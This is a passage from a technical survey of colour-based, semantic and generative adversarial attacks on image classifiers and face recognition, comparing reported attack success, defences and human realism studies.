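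The attack leaves every pixel in place. It rewrites the image in HSV, a colour system with three numbers per pixel. Hue is the position on the colour wheel and runs from 0 (red) through yellow, green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is how vivid the colour is, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers and stands for brightness. The attacker adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

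h′ = (h + δH) mod 1
s′ = s + δS, cut off at 0 and 1
v′ = v.

A brick-red pixel with the RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has a hue of 0. A hue shift of one third turns it green, with the values (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The red and green values each change by 0.6, about 19 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

Hosseini and Poovendran had only two numbers to choose, a hue shift and a saturation shift, so they searched at random. The attacker tries up to 1,000 pairs and stops at the first one that fools the network. The hue shift can take any value, while the range for the saturation shift starts at zero and widens with each trial, so the search tries natural-looking versions before grey or garish ones. The attack needs only the network's outputs.

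On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue shift was enough to cause an error. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, it succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image on average. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes did hardly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. A VGG16 trained on both the original images and randomly recoloured copies was still 69.1% accurate under attack.

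The altered objects remain recognisable, but many of the pictures would not pass for untouched photographs. Laidlaw and Feizi complain of green skies and purple grass. For *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 74 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs averaged 0.92 and the recoloured ones −1.06.

The attack was also much weaker in Fazlija and colleagues' tests, where it fooled an ImageNet network with ℓ∞ adversarial training on only 14.2% of the images. On CIFAR-10, it had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network on about 90% of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The two figures are hard to compare, because Fazlija and colleagues used only photographs that showed a single object and that the network classified correctly with high confidence before the attack.

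### From a colour shift to a threat model

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) turned the idea of a uniform change into a general threat model. They set it beside the usual additive one:

additive: (x1, …, xn) → (x1 + δ1, …, xn + δn)
functional: (x1, …, xn) → (f(x1), …, f(xn)).

In the functional model, the attacker applies one function f to every feature, instead of picking a separate change for each as in the additive model. A feature can be a pixel's three colour values together, in which case two pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. Outlines and shading therefore tend to survive, and people tolerate a larger change than they would if each pixel changed independently. Special cases include the hue and saturation shift, f(h, s, v) = (h + δH, s + δS, v), and the photographic negative, f(x) = 1 − x.

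An unrestricted f could still ruin the picture, so Laidlaw and Feizi propose two limits. One caps the size of the change:

|f(x) − x| ≤ ε for every x.

The other demands smoothness. Similar colours must move in a similar way:

if ‖xi − xj‖ ≤ r, then ‖(f(xi) − xi) − (f(xj) − xj)‖ ≤ ε_smooth.

The smoothness limit makes f change similar colours in similar ways, so an attacker who lightens the greens has to lighten the yellow-greens too. Without it, the attacker could change nearly every pixel separately, because few pixels in a photograph share exactly the same colour. The functional model would then be little more than an additive one with a larger ε.

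Laidlaw and Feizi also considered a Lipschitz limit, which caps the distance between any two colours after f is applied, relative to their original distance. They decided against it because a function that turns the whole image one colour would satisfy any such limit.

### Darkening plus noise

An attacker can combine the two models by changing all pixels with one function and then adding a small separate change to each. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that the combination allows images that neither model allows alone. Their theorem concerns a greyscale image with at least two pixels. The additive attacker may change each pixel by up to ε1, and the functional attacker may multiply all pixels by one number c between 1 − ε2 and 1 + ε2, where ε2 is larger than ε1. The result holds if at least one pixel is brighter than ε1/ε2.

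A two-pixel example shows why. Let ε1 = 0.03 and ε2 = 0.1, and let the pixels be 0.5 and 0.8, both above the threshold of 0.3. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and then adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72.

- The additive attacker cannot produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by 0.08 and the limit is 0.03.
- The functional attacker cannot produce it either. Getting from 0.5 to 0.48 takes c = 0.96, getting from 0.8 to 0.72 takes c = 0.90, and there is only one c.

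The general proof uses the same construction, darkening every pixel by the full fraction ε2 and then brightening one pixel by ε1. Another pixel, with brightness x, has dropped by ε2·x, which exceeds ε1 exactly when x is greater than ε1/ε2. The combined attacker can still make every change allowed by either original model, by choosing c = 1 or adding no noise.

The theorem describes which images an attacker may submit. It doesn't show that any network misclassifies the additional images, so experiments are needed to determine how much combining attacks helps in practice.

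### How ReColorAdv finds the function

ReColorAdv, an attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, changes the colours of an image. It treats each colour as a point in a cube whose three axes are the colour channels, and searches for a function that moves these points.

A computer cannot store a separate output for every possible colour, so the attack stores outputs only on a lattice, a regular grid of points in the cube. The main version uses 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points. Most pixels have colours that fall between lattice points, inside a small box with eight of them at its corners. Trilinear interpolation mixes the outputs stored at those corners:

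f(x) = Σ θj · (1 − |a − aj|) · (1 − |b − bj|) · (1 − |c − cj|),

where (a, b, c) is the pixel's colour measured in lattice steps, (aj, bj, cj) is corner j and θj is the output stored there. This is the bilinear rule for rotated images with one more dimension. A colour a quarter of the way along the first axis of its box and halfway along the other two gives each of the four nearer corners a weight of 0.1875 and each of the four farther ones 0.0625.

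The attacker then solves

minimise over f: L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f),

while keeping every stored output within ε of its original colour along each axis. L_adv is the lead of the correct label's score over the best other score, and it is zero once another label has caught up. L_smooth takes each pair of neighbouring lattice points g and g′ and adds up the differences in how they move, ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(g′) − g′)‖. The stAdv attack uses nearly the same penalty for its warps, except that its arrows point across the picture and these point across the colour cube. The weight λ is 0.05.

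PGD adjusts the stored outputs instead of the pixels and clips any that exceed the limit. After 300 steps, it keeps the version with the lowest loss. Clipping the lattice points keeps every pixel within bounds, because a pixel's displacement is a weighted average of the displacements at the eight lattice points around it. A penalty encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it, so the attacker can accept a rougher recolouring if that brings the network closer to an error.

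The choice of colour system matters because distances between RGB values match perceived differences poorly. RGB also has no separate number for brightness, whereas CIELUV has one, L, and expresses the rest of the colour in U and V. Its designers spaced the colours so that equal distances look roughly equally different. A fixed limit in CIELUV therefore restricts the attacker more where people notice colour changes more.

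Laidlaw and Feizi allowed changes of 0.1 per channel in RGB, about three times the usual pixel limit. In CIELUV, with each axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they allowed 0.06, or 6 points on the 100-point lightness scale. They give the limit for U and V as 3 units, to restrain changes of hue, but their rescaling formula makes it 12, so it is not quite clear how far the attack could shift hue. They also kept the lattice coarse along L. With a finer one, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

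The attack looked better and was stronger in CIELUV than in RGB, where it left bright green patches. It reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 3.0% in CIELUV and 5.9% in RGB. The gap was wider on a network trained with TRADES, where accuracy was 59.2% with CIELUV and 81.3% with RGB. In a separate comparison on an undefended network, two other colour spaces gave stronger attacks than CIELUV. Accuracy fell to 4.4% with CIELUV, 2.6% with YPbPr (a system made for video signals) and 2.1% with an approximation of HSV, but neither of the other two represents human colour perception accurately.

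### Reading the CIFAR-10 results

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 against each combination of three attacks and tested every network against every combination. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Colour" means ReColorAdv in CIELUV unless marked RGB, "pixels" means an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255, and "warp" means stAdv.

| Trained against | No attack | Pixels | Warp | Colour | Colour (RGB) | Warp + pixels | Colour + pixels | Colour + warp | All three |
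|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Pixels | 84.8 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 50.6 | 74.9 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| Warp | 82.7 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Colour + warp | 89.5 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Colour + pixels | 88.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 36.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
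| Warp + pixels | 82.1 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| All three | 88.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Pixels, with TRADES | 84.4 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Nothing, grey images | 88.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Colour, grey images | 85.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Recolouring reduces the undefended network's accuracy to near zero, but norm-based defences remain partly effective. The TRADES network kept 59.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv, more than the 53.6% it kept under the pixel attack it was trained against. Even plain adversarial training on pixel changes left 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 45.8% for the network trained on recoloured images. Training on recoloured images gave much less protection against the pixel attack, leaving only 5.7% accuracy.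 Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that some robustness carries over because both attacks alter pixels in place, whereas a warp moves features.

Hosseini and Poovendran measured 8.4% on a norm-trained network, but their attacker could change the hue by any amount, while ReColorAdv may change each colour only slightly. Norm-based training evidently protects against small colour changes but fails against large ones.

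Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using a larger CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The network kept 56.3% accuracy under ReColorAdv, 51.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 6.3% under stAdv. The 56.3% is probably too high, because they ran ReColorAdv for only 20 steps. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, increasing the steps from 100 to 300 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2%.

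The norm used in training also affects accuracy under recolouring. Networks that Dai and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes kept 33.7% accuracy under recolouring in one experiment and 44.9% in another. Adding a penalty on how far random noise shifts the scores raised the ℓ∞ network's accuracy under recolouring to 70.5% without any recoloured training images, but lowered its accuracy by about five points both on unaltered images and under the ℓ∞ attack.

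### What the combinations do

Combining all three attacks reduced the TRADES network's accuracy to 5.7%. Most of that drop occurs without the colour change, since warping and pixel changes alone reduced accuracy to 8.6%.

Colour changes matter more when combined with the pixel attack. On its own, ReColorAdv lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and the pixel attack lowered it by 30.8. Even if the two had fooled the network on entirely different images, accuracy would have dropped by only 56 points, to 28.4%. The combined attack lowered it to 22.0%, so for at least 6% of the test images, the combined search found an adversarial example where neither search did alone. We would expect this if the additional images in the theorem are useful to an attacker.

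The network trained on all three attacks at once was only 3.6% accurate against the full combination, which Laidlaw and Feizi believed to be the lowest accuracy reported for an adversarially trained network. It was also less accurate than the pixel-trained network against each single attack, with 17.2% versus 50.6% for colour changes, 7.3% versus 30.6% for pixel changes, and 3.5% versus 16.0% for warping. A network trained only on warps and pixel changes was 42.7% accurate against recolouring, more than twice the accuracy of the network trained on all three attacks.

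The likely cause is that the search for attacks during training was too short. A combined attack has many more numbers to adjust, yet training used only 100 steps and the test used 300. When the test also used 100 steps, the network trained on everything kept 18.0% accuracy under the pixel attack instead of 7.3%, and 8.8% instead of 3.6% under the full combination. It had partly learned to resist attacks that stopped early. Later researchers had more success with training against several attacks.

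TRADES was the best defence against almost every attack, though the comparison may not be quite fair. The ResNet-32 networks were trained on batches of half ordinary and half attacked images, and the TRADES examples that Laidlaw and Feizi display come from a WideResNet, a larger network.

### Grey pictures and measured distance

Laidlaw and Feizi trained networks that convert every image to grey before classifying it, but this gave little protection against ReColorAdv. Conversion raised the undefended network's accuracy under attack only from 3.0% to 4.1%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 88.3%. When the network was also trained on recoloured images, conversion reduced accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 38.9%. A grey image still records brightness, which ReColorAdv can change by lightening some colours and darkening others.

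Laidlaw and Feizi also tested whether combining attacks makes the changes easier to see. They varied the limits on ReColorAdv and on the pixel attack and measured the LPIPS distance between original and altered images, but they did not ask people to judge the images. Adding the second attack sharply increased errors, while the distance rose only slightly and occasionally fell. For a given error rate, some mixture of the two attacks gave the smallest distance. An attacker can split the change between them and keep each part small.

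### Colour curves borrowed from photo editing

ReColorAdv's function has thousands of stored values, too many for a photographer to reproduce by hand, but a much simpler function is nearly as effective. When Laidlaw and Feizi restricted f to three separate curves, one each for red, green and blue, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full RGB version.

Photo editors offer exactly such curves. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, built their attack ACE on one made of K straight pieces. For a pixel value x in the k-th piece, the new value is

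F(x) = θ1 + … + θ(k−1) + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θk,

where the θ's are not negative and sum to 1. Each θ is the height that the curve gains over one piece. If they all equal 1/K, the picture stays the same. With K = 4 and heights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a value of 0.6 lies in the third piece and becomes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. The curve never falls, so it cannot reverse the order of dark and light within a channel.

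The attacker minimises the correct label's lead plus λ · Σ(θi − 1/K)², a penalty that grows as the colours move away from the original. Without the penalty, the colours become unrealistic. With 64 pieces and λ = 5, ACE fooled Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, on 93.2% of 1,000 test images. ReColorAdv fooled it on 79.3% with a limit of 16/255 and 89.2% with a limit of 51/255. The ACE images made for Inception-v3 also fooled ResNet-50 16.4% of the time, compared with at most 5.4% for three standard attacks that make small pixel changes.

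Gradient search worked far better than random search here, the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations. When Zhao and colleagues used more pieces, gradient search improved because it could make finer adjustments, but random search got worse because successful curves became too rare to find by chance. Random search is practical for an attacker with two or three numbers to set, as Hosseini and Poovendran had, but becomes impractical well before there are 64.

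In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) replaced the penalty with a hard limit so that they could vary the attack's strength systematically. They objected that ReColorAdv describes its recolouring on a lattice but limits it through pixel bounds and a smoothness penalty, which makes it hard to state what the attacker may do. In their attack, AdvCF, the steepest piece of the curve may be at most ε times as steep as the shallowest.

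They then repeated the comparison between colour and norm-based training on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Colour filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 86.7 | 49.6 | 16.5 |
| Against the colour filter | 87.2 | 5.5 | 54.0 |

Norm-based training helps much less against the colour filter than it did against ReColorAdv, and filter training gives no protection against pixel changes. At this setting the filter can change pixels by much more than ReColorAdv's 0.06, so the result for norm-based training falls between those for ReColorAdv and the full hue shift. The robustness of a norm-trained network to recolouring depends mainly on how much recolouring the threat model allows.

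Ordinary filters do little harm by themselves. Two popular Instagram styles, Nashville and Toaster, lowered a network's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When Zhao and colleagues had the attack search for errors while staying close to the look of these styles, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%. The resulting images would look like pictures with a familiar kind of filter.

Pictures from the plain curve attack look less convincing. In their first paper, Zhao and colleagues judged from examples that ACE gave smoother pictures with fewer artefacts than ReColorAdv. For the second, they asked 262 online workers which of two altered pictures they would rather share on social media, and the workers preferred ReColorAdv to AdvCF 67.1% of the time. ReColorAdv limits changes in hue and relies more on brightness, so its pictures only look faded, whereas a colour curve can turn a familiar object an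 implausible colour.

Zhao and colleagues also tested simple clean-up steps against attacks that didn't take them into account. JPEG compression and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removed the effect of pixel attacks more often than that of colour attacks. Converting to grey worked more often on colour attacks, though less well on ReColorAdv than on the others. That result doesn't contradict Laidlaw and Feizi's, because their attacker knew about the conversion and could change brightness to get around it.

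Other attacks in this family use different filters. *ALA* (2022) adjusts only lightness, and *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) trains a network to produce the changes. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) needs no editing software, since the attacker covers the view with a single sheet of coloured film. In a simulation with 50,000 ImageNet pictures and 27 film colours, every colour lowered ResNet-50's accuracy. Magenta lowered it the most, by about 37 points to 49.27%. This attack used the same film for every picture and required no search.

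### When colour is part of the answer

Training on random hue shifts, as Hosseini and Poovendran did, makes a network ignore hue. This loses little accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ships and frogs come in many colours, but it would be a poor defence for a system that has to distinguish ripe tomatoes from green ones.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) deals with this conflict in robots, whose control models turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The attacker shines a spotlight on the scene. The paper's defence, ChromaGuard, varies the brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness of training pictures over wide ranges but leaves hue unchanged. On a task in which the robot had to choose an object by its colour, a model called SmolVLA trained this way succeeded 88.8% of the time under attack. The success rate was only 45.0% with narrower ranges for brightness and saturation,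 and 60.0% when brightness was not varied. In normal light, none of these versions picked up an object of the wrong colour. Because ChromaGuard keeps hue fixed, its training includes no examples of the hue shifts used in the first colour attacks on classifiers.

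## Edits guided by image content, and whether the label survives

A hue shift that turns a red car blue also gives the grass beside it an unlikely colour. People accept almost any colour on a car or a curtain, but only a narrow range on skin, sky and grass. An attacker who knows what each part of a picture shows can therefore make large colour changes where people will accept them. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) bases its attack on this difference.

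ColorFool first runs a segmentation network, which sorts the pixels of a photograph into regions such as "wall" or "tree". It singles out people, vegetation, sky and water, whose colours viewers watch closely. It then converts the image to Lab, which uses one number for lightness and two for colour. The first colour number, a, runs from green at −128 to red at 127, and the second, b, runs from blue to yellow on the same scale. The attack leaves lightness and the colours of people unchanged. Vegetation has to stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour. For example, if the a values of a lawn run from −40 to −10, the attack may add at most 10, which brings the least green pixels to 0, or subtract at most 88, which brings the greenest to −128.

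Like Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, ColorFool searches at random, needs only the network's outputs and tries the mildest edits first. Trial n of N scales its randomly drawn colour shifts by n/N. On ImageNet, this changed the attacked network's answer for 92% to 99.5% of images, depending on the network. Images made to fool ResNet-50 also changed the answer of the smaller ResNet-18 35% of the time and that of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, 59% of the time. Images made to fool AlexNet changed ResNet-50's answer only 11% of the time.

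On CIFAR-10, Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked a network defended by adversarial training on pixel changes and by a loss function meant to separate the classes inside the network. ColorFool fooled it 99.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a standard ℓ∞ attack. ColorFool without its natural colour ranges still reached 99.8%, so the size of the colour change explains the result on these small images, and knowing what the scene contains adds almost nothing.

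### A colouriser, a texture and a library of colours

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a neural network to choose plausible colours. Their attack, cAdv, discards a photograph's colours and keeps its lightness. A network trained to colour grey photographs then recolours the image using hints, which are small patches of a given colour at given places. The attacker uses gradients through the classifier and the colourisation network to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants.

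To keep the result believable, cAdv uses the colouriser's uncertainty. For each pixel, the colouriser gives a probability for every possible colour. On a road nearly all the probability falls on grey, while on an umbrella it spreads over many colours. The attack groups the picture into eight clusters by colour and takes 50 starting hints from the true colours of the four clusters with the least uncertainty, so roads mostly stay grey while umbrellas can change colour.

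When Bhattad and colleagues had the attack change the colouriser's weights instead of the hints, the colours became unrealistic. In a photograph of a car that they altered to make a classifier label it "tench", a fish, the road turned blue. Classifiers evidently associate some colours with some classes.

Their other attack, tAdv, borrows texture. It searches the target class for the image whose internal features lie closest to those of the victim image, and copies that image's texture statistics:

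G(i, j) = Σp fi(p) · fj(p).

Here fi(p) is the response of pattern detector i at position p in one layer of a trained network, and fj(p) is the response of detector j in the next layer. The sum records which patterns occur together but not where, which is roughly what people mean by texture. The attack minimises 250 times the gap between the two images' statistics plus 0.001 times the classification loss. It stops after 14 optimisation steps; if it keeps running, the photograph starts to look like a painting.

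The colour attack (cAdv) and the texture attack (tAdv) both need a network's gradients. With access to gradients, they produced the chosen label on three undefended ImageNet networks 98% to 100% of the time. When the images were tested on a network they were not made for, cAdv succeeded 18% to 31% of the time and tAdv 20% to 35%. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 gave the chosen label for 12.5% of cAdv images and 2.1% of tAdv images, compared with 14.1% and 10.9% for an ordinary ResNet-152. Adversarial training therefore removed most of the texture attack's remaining success but little of the colour attack's. Neither figure for the defended network measures how it would fare against attacks made with its own gradients.

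*Natural Color Fool* criticises ColorFool for relying on its designers' intuition about natural colours, and replaces that intuition with measured ones. Its library holds 20 colour distributions from real photographs for each of 150 kinds of object. The attack, NCF, segments the picture, draws a distribution at random for each kind of object in it, and mixes these in proportion to the area each object covers. It then transforms the colour x of every pixel:

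x′ = T(x − μ) + μH, where T Σ Tᵀ = ΣH.

The vectors μ and μH are the average colours of the original and of the target mixture, Σ and ΣH describe how the three colour channels vary together in each, and T is a 3 × 3 matrix. The attack tries 50 target mixtures on a substitute network, keeps the most damaging one, and then uses the substitute's gradients to adjust T, changing no entry by more than 0.2. It repeats this process ten times and submits the best result. The same T applies to the whole picture, so NCF is still a functional perturbation, although the objects in the scene influence which function the attacker picks.

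NCF was designed for attackers who cannot see the target network. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, 11 defended systems misclassified an average of 48.1% of the images NCF altered, compared with 34.8% for ColorFool and 27.9% for cAdv. These systems already misclassified about 16% of the unaltered images, so the attack added errors on roughly a third of the images. The error rate of an adversarially trained ResNeXt, another convolutional network, rose from 19.8% to 60.1%. Methods that clean up the input increased the errors. NCF fooled a plain VGG-19 on 57.7% of images, and on 62.6% when they were JPEG-compressed first, because compression preserved the colours and blurred details the network needed.

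### Editing the code instead of the pixels

A generative model produces a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. A small change to the code can coherently alter an object's shape, age or lighting, which no pixel-by-pixel search would find. Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn the code into a picture in one pass. According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), their image quality was limited. More seriously, *AdvDiff* (2023) says that GANs are so sensitive to their codes that an adversarial change can produce a picture of something else.

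Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes how to edit an existing photograph with one. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent code, and the program runs the denoising steps backwards to find the noisy code that the model would turn back into the same picture. The attacker changes this noisy code, has the model denoise it, and decodes the result.

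The attacks differ in how they hold on to the original. DiffAttack optimises the latent code and uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record what parts of the picture relate to each other, to preserve the layout. ACA searches along a low-dimensional surface in the latent space and approximates the gradient of the long denoising chain, because the exact one is expensive. AdvPP draws samples from a product of two probabilities,

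p(x) ∝ p_victim(x | target label) · p_distance(x | original),

where the first factor is high when the classifier leans towards the wrong label, and the second is high when the picture stays close in meaning to the original. *ScoreAdv* follows the target network's gradient at every denoising step and can use a map of the important regions in a reference photograph to carry over its content.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) needs only a substitute network's gradients. It searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and randomly resizes and crops the picture during the search so that the result doesn't depend on one input size. It reports strong transfer to convolutional networks and vision transformers. It also penalises pixel changes beyond an ℓ∞ limit, so it is partly a conventional norm-bounded attack that uses a generator to find smoother changes.

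BoundStyle, from Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, targets face recognition. A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of features, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their features are similar enough. The attacker wants it to reject a true match. BoundStyle finds the latent code l from which StyleGAN3, a recent GAN, reproduces the attacker's photograph almost exactly, and then minimises

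sim( F(G(l + δ)), F(xe) ), with ‖δ‖2 ≤ β.

G is the generator, F is the feature extractor, xe is the photograph on file, and sim is the similarity between the two sets of features. The attack uses PGD with up to 30 steps, except that the ball of radius β lies in the latent space. Shapira and colleagues found that the main directions in which the attack moved the latent codes corresponded to ageing, lighting, smoother and younger skin, head pose and face width.

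BoundStyle uses the network's gradients, but its pictures also work well on other networks. On a scale where 1 means pictures fool other networks as often as the one they were made for, it scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, two collections of face photographs. DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack from 2025, scored 0.43 and 0.68. BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds per picture and DiffPrivate 79, which matters when training on the pictures, as Shapira and colleagues do for their defence StyleAT.

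### Do the pictures look altered?

All these success rates count how often an edit changed a network's prediction. Whether they measure a threat depends on what people see in the edited image. If the edit turns one animal into another, the result is not an adversarial example, however flawless it looks, because the definition requires the correct label to stay the same. A photograph of a car on a road that has been turned crimson can still qualify, because it still shows a car. Such visible tampering matters where a person looks at the images, but much less for an upload filter that nobody supervises.

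Fazlija and colleagues put both demands into a formal definition. Besides the usual conditions on the label, it requires that people's average realism ratings for the altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ. They set Δ = 0.2 and tested this requirement with 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). All the attacks had targeted a ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ adversarial training.

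| Attack | Success (%) | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

No attack produced images that came close to passing as real photographs. NCF fooled the network most often, but its edits were also the most obvious. AdvPP's images were the most convincing, but they hardly ever fooled the network. AdvPP and ACA did make people less sure of the real photographs, which took longer to rate and received lower scores. The 2025 preference-alignment paper treats visual consistency and attack success as conflicting aims, and the table supports this at least for NCF and AdvPP, the two extremes.

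Earlier user studies reported results much more favourable to the attacks. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture for three seconds and asked which was real. People chose the cAdv version about 48% of the time and the tAdv version 43%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that attacking a robust network requires larger changes, and that researchers may select flattering examples for their papers. They also screened participants for colour blindness and inattention. Inattentive participants in a two-way choice push the result towards 50%, which makes the attack look more successful.

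Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgment. *ColorFool* and *Natural Color Fool* both relied on NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. ColorFool's altered ImageNet images scored 5.23 to 5.24, and the originals scored 5.23. Such a score may show that a picture is pleasant, but it can't show whether people would notice the change.

Limits on LPIPS are meant to solve this by comparing each altered picture with its original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such measures. The best rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA the correlation was close to zero. NCF ranked first on another set of scores, which mostly compared whole collections of images. GPT-4o did better as a first screen, marking 95% of the NCF images as modified, but it caught only 29% of those from AdvPP.

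### Does the label survive?

Neither Fazlija and colleagues nor Bhattad and colleagues asked participants what the pictures showed. The more serious objection, that an edit may change the correct label, is therefore untested, even for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Most recoloured photographs probably keep their label, since people recognise objects by shape, but it is much less clear whether the label survives edits that redraw the object.

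Shapira and colleagues showed 181 people pairs of photographs, some with one picture altered, and asked whether both showed the same person. The table compares people's accuracy on true matches with the average accuracy of seven undefended networks under white-box attack, in per cent. The people saw a mixture of pictures from both collections.

| Limit β | People | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face |
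|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 85 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 93.1 | 81.3 |
| 1.5 | 57.3 | 86.0 | 72.6 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 74.1 | 59.7 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 37.1 |

At every limit, the networks recognised more of the altered faces than people did. When a network rejects a match at β = 3, two-thirds of human judgements on such pairs agree with it, so it is hard to call most of these rejections errors. Shapira and colleagues describe the highest setting as a stress test, not a realistic attack. Some of the failures are surely genuine, because people and networks may fail on different pictures, and a friend of the person shown would probably do better than a stranger. But we can't tell how many from the averages, and the headline drop from 99% to 46% overstates the networks' weakness.

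DiffPrivate shows the opposite pattern. At its highest setting, people still matched 47% of the pairs, while the networks matched about 35% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues found that this apparent advantage comes partly from fine pixel noise that accompanies the visible edit. Simple filters such as JPEG compression, which remove fine noise but leave a changed expression or hairline in place, raised the networks' accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but by at most 6 against BoundStyle. BoundStyle's changes are also smoother, with over 90% of their energy at frequencies about half as high as for DiffPrivate.

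Filtering is therefore an easy test for anyone proposing a semantic attack. If the attack stops working after mild compression, the network was probably reacting to noise rather than to the change in the person's age or pose. Passing the test doesn't show that the label still applies, because BoundStyle passes it and still makes many faces unrecognisable.

Another reply is to limit the parameters, as ColorFool does with its colour ranges and BoundStyle does with β. The face study shows that limiting β controls how much accuracy people lose, but their accuracy falls steadily as β grows, so there is no natural cutoff. Even at β = 1, people lose 20 points, more than the networks do.

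No limit of this kind can be exactly right, for a general reason that *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states as a lemma. A distance is aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving a new image the label of the nearest one. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task completely. With any other distance, whether ℓ2, LPIPS or length in a latent space, there are images for which some harmless change is at least as large as some change that alters the label, so a limit either excludes the harmless change or allows the one that alters the label.

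### When the label changes and the answer does not

Suppose the limit lets in a picture whose label has changed. A network that withstands every change within the limit must give this picture the old label, and will be wrong because it is robust. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example. It satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, and people give x* a different valid label from x.

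The researchers made such images from 100 MNIST digits. For each digit, a program searched the data for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. One version limited the number of changed pixels. In that version, the program grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and copied only some of them into the original. Turning an eight into a three, for instance, means erasing a few strokes on the left. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second version limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

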